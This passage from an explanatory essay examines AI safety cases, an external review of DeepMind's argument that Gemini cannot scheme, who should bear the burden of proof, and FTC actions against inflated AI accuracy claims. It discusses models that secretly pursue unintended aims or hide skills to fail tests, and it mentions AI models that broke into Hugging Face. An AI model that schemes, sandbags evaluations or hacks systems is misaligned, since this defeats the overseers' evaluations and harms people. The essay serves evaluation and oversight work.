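The prediction that 2027 will resemble the pilot is probably the weakest part. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI applications run on another company's model, which can change without notice. The city's contract could require the vendor to keep version 3 running until the city has tested a replacement. The paper also notes that operators often compare AI with a human process that nobody certified as safe. The city's absolute limit of 1 in 200 guards against this, because a system that only matched bad caseworkers wouldn't meet it.

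### Whether the method suits AI

Buhl and colleagues want the developers of the most powerful models to write safety cases about catastrophic risks. Writing out the argument makes its gaps easier to find, and developers can choose methods that suit each model.

In their illustration, the developer must show that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody could show this by counting events, because the rule of three would require about 30 million years of use without one. The developer instead argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried, and supports this with tests of specific dangerous skills.

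This argument gets weaker as models improve. It would be hard to make about the hacking abilities of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Buhl and colleagues expected this problem and wrote that developers of more dangerous models would have to argue that safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. They said nobody yet knew how to establish this reliably.

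Habli and colleagues at the University of York object that safety cases for frontier models treat the model separately from the setting where people use it. Their "BIG" argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) covers the model, the system around it and the ethical trade-offs together. In one of their examples, an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis might suggest a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Developers can penalise this mistake in training, but they need clinicians to tell them it is dangerous, and a hospital also needs staff who feel free to overrule the AI.

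The same applies to the city's software. Its flags could be equally accurate in two offices and still do far more harm in the one where caseworkers have only two minutes per application.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is more critical, arguing that frontier developers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of the method. In aviation, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions from the first design onwards, and the final tests only add to that evidence. Frontier AI developers mostly start the safety case once the model exists, and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. One published template gives evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough.

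Feakins and colleagues add that developers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power. This justification fails if developers leave out the methods those industries use.

They are right about the gap in method, and the city could act on their advice by starting its safety case before it buys any software. But the full traditional method isn't well tested either. Buhl and colleagues and Habli and colleagues both acknowledge there is little solid evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Industries have adopted safety cases mainly because experienced people find them sensible.

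### Authors who have already decided

The people who write a safety case usually want to use the system. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Habli and colleagues cite the review as a warning that safety cases can become a paperwork exercise.

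Feakins and colleagues report a related complaint about frontier AI from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort people's judgement, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

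Outside review is one possible remedy. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument about scheming by its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A scheming AI secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

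Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. They found the top claim too vague to assess because DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", and "internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

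The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to the idea that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. Knight's loss falls short of the $1 billion the reviewers used to define severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the better example. Both were accidents, but they show that ordinary oversight can fail to stop a single bad change.

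The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on the tested tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. We weigh a result this way by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose we think a model is as likely to have a dangerous skill as to lack it, and the model then fails a test of that skill. A model without the skill would fail 95% of the time. If a model with the skill would fail only 5% of the time, the probability that this model lacks the skill rises from 50% to 95%. But if a model with the skill might hide it and fail 80% of the time, the probability rises only to 54%.

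Barrett and colleagues recommend several ways to counter the authors' bias.

- Reviewers should try to show that the system is unsafe, and form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's.
- They should write "counter-cases", which argue against the weakest parts of the safety case. One of theirs argued that AI can produce work faster than people can check it.
- The developer should list every known defeater and either resolve it or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.
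- Developers should publish as much as they can and show the confidential parts to trusted reviewers.

Not everyone agrees about the second of these. Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected "risk cases", a similar idea in which someone argues that a system is dangerous. Still, the city could try a counter-case cheaply by paying a welfare rights group to write one before the launch and publishing it alongside the safety case.

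The review doesn't show that Gemini was dangerous. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which may have had answers it hadn't published, and people who set out to find gaps usually find some. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit, which gave them much more to criticise than if it had published only "our model is safe".

### Who should have to prove it

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the operator. Many people think governments should instead have to show evidence of harm before they restrict an AI system.

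Restrictions can also hurt people. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about 840 more injury crashes than its cars did over the same distance. If a regulator had first insisted on proof about deaths, the cars would have stayed off the road, and many of those crashes might have happened, injuring people who would never have known that a safer car had been available.

Complete proof of safety is also impossible. Even when no harms are observed, the upper bound on the rate of harm stays above zero, so an opponent can keep asking for more evidence. A rule based on a guess may not address the real danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends concentrating on "marginal risk", the risk an AI model adds to what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. A critic of AI screening would then have to show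 that it is worse than the caseworkers it assists.

The first argument for putting the burden of proof on operators is that they hold the data. An applicant for housing benefit sees one letter, while the city has 50,000 decisions, knows which version of the software it used and can run a trial. If applicants have to prove harm before the city must investigate, the city is better off not looking. Australia's government kept Robodebt going for years while people contested their debts one at a time.

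Waiting for harm can also mean acting too late. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence includes reasoning and simulation as well as past injuries, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. They also describe how tobacco and oil companies misrepresented what they knew about their products' dangers, but don't suggest that AI companies have the same motives.

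In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) argues that companies can use demands for evidence to delay regulation. The paper quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

Demands for proof are not always cynical, and they also stop governments from banning useful things because of a rumour. An honest sceptic asks for the same evidence as a cynical one, so a better test of a company's sincerity is whether it supports measures that would produce that evidence, such as audits and access for researchers.

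Hiscott proposes rules of this kind, which would require developers to register their models, document risky behaviour and monitor the effects on society. Hiscott compares them to nutrition labels, which restrict a food company much less than a ban on an ingredient would. Complying would still cost money, and for a small company an expensive enough process can amount to a ban. But the rules should appeal to both sides, because they would produce the evidence that each side says it wants. The two sides would still disagree about whether people may use the system while that evidence is being gathered.

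### How the standard changes with the stakes

The answer should depend on what happens if the decision is wrong. Let B be the benefit of using a system that turns out to be safe, H the loss from using one that turns out to be harmful, and p the probability that it is harmful. On average, using the system does more good than harm if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

which is the same as

p < B/(B + H)

| Loss if harmful, compared with the benefit if safe | Use the system only if the chance that it is harmful is below |
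| --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |

When the loss and the benefit are equal, the evidence only has to show that the system is more likely safe than not. It has to be much stronger if an error could make someone lose their home.

Reversibility reduces H. Suppose the loss would be 99 times the benefit, but a good appeal process would repair 80% of the loss. The remaining loss is about 20 times the benefit, and the acceptable chance of harm rises from 1% to about 5%. An operator who relies on such repairs should have to show that they happen. A small pilot also reduces H, because fewer people are exposed if the system is harmful.

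The formula has a serious limitation because it lets one person's gain cancel out another's loss, which a rights assessor wouldn't accept.

Who should have to estimate p depends partly on who has access to the data. It would be reasonable for critics to first show a plausible way the system could do serious harm, and for the operator then to produce the data. If the operator refuses, a regulator can fairly assume the highest value of p that the other evidence allows.

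Safety engineers also vary the standard. Barrett and colleagues base it on how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it and whether anyone could control it. They found that all three factors called for a very rigorous argument in DeepMind's case.

### What US law requires of advertisers

American law already puts the burden of proof on a company when it advertises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective product claim before making it. A company without one breaks the law even if the claim later proves true, although the FTC says suing would often be inappropriate in that case.

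How much evidence the FTC considers reasonable depends on six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts would expect. The FTC is therefore weighing something close to H and B. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* supports this kind of weighing, using the example of health claims for breakfast cereals. Demanding very strong proof of those claims would have been a mistake, because a false claim would have done little damage and a true one could improve many people's diets. Stronger proof makes sense for a claim that a chatbot can recognise a heart attack, because someone could die if it is false.

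Some claims need a particular kind of evidence. An advertiser who says "tests prove" must have the tests. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* says that claims about safety features need scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered objectively, using methods their profession accepts. A company that claims its product treats a serious disease needs at least one randomised clinical trial.

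Workado, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, advertised an accuracy of over 98%. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the company had trained or adjusted its model only for academic writing, while its customers mostly submitted marketing material. The detector was right about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text.

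Workado settled with the FTC, and the final order allows it to advertise how well its detectors work only if it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep that evidence and report to the FTC on its compliance. The proposed order also required it to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a hospital learns nothing from the second unless it knows how "critical" differs from "severe". The Texas attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by the figures.

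By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination to support its claim. The company said it selected summaries at random, used a second AI to flag possible severe errors, and had a physician review the flagged summaries. If the second AI caught only half of the severe errors, Pieces would have needed to check 600,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, which was enough for such a check. About 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination at the claimed limit, compared with 5,400 at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

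Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth, because the attorney general's office didn't answer Healthcare Dive's questions about how it investigated. Pieces paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain its metrics in its advertising or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It must also tell customers about known risks, including injuries that inaccurate output could cause. The terms last five years, though Pieces can ask to end them after one.

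The FTC is still pursuing false claims about AI. In August 2026, it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for falsely claiming to offer an AI marketing service called "Active Listening".

The FTC made a more disputed proposal in July. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the proposal concerns developers who change their models' output to comply with state laws. The FTC says such changes can make the output less accurate. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the FTC names no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. On this view, a regulator that demands evidence from companies should also have evidence before it acts.

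The advertising rule also has a large gap, because it covers only what a company chooses to claim. Workado and Pieces got into trouble over precise, checkable figures. A competitor that promised only to "take accuracy seriously" would have been much harder to challenge, even if its product made more mistakes.
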